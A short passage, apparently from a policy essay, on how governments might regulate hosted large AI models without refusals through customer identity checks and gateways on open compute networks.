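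Governments can accept that argument and still treat the largest models differently when someone offers to run them for strangers. A company that hosts such a model without refusals could check its customers' identities without stopping anyone from downloading the weights. An open network with a gateway could do the same. A network without a gateway would have to persuade each computer's owner to turn away paying customers, and the owners who agreed would lose business to those who didn't.
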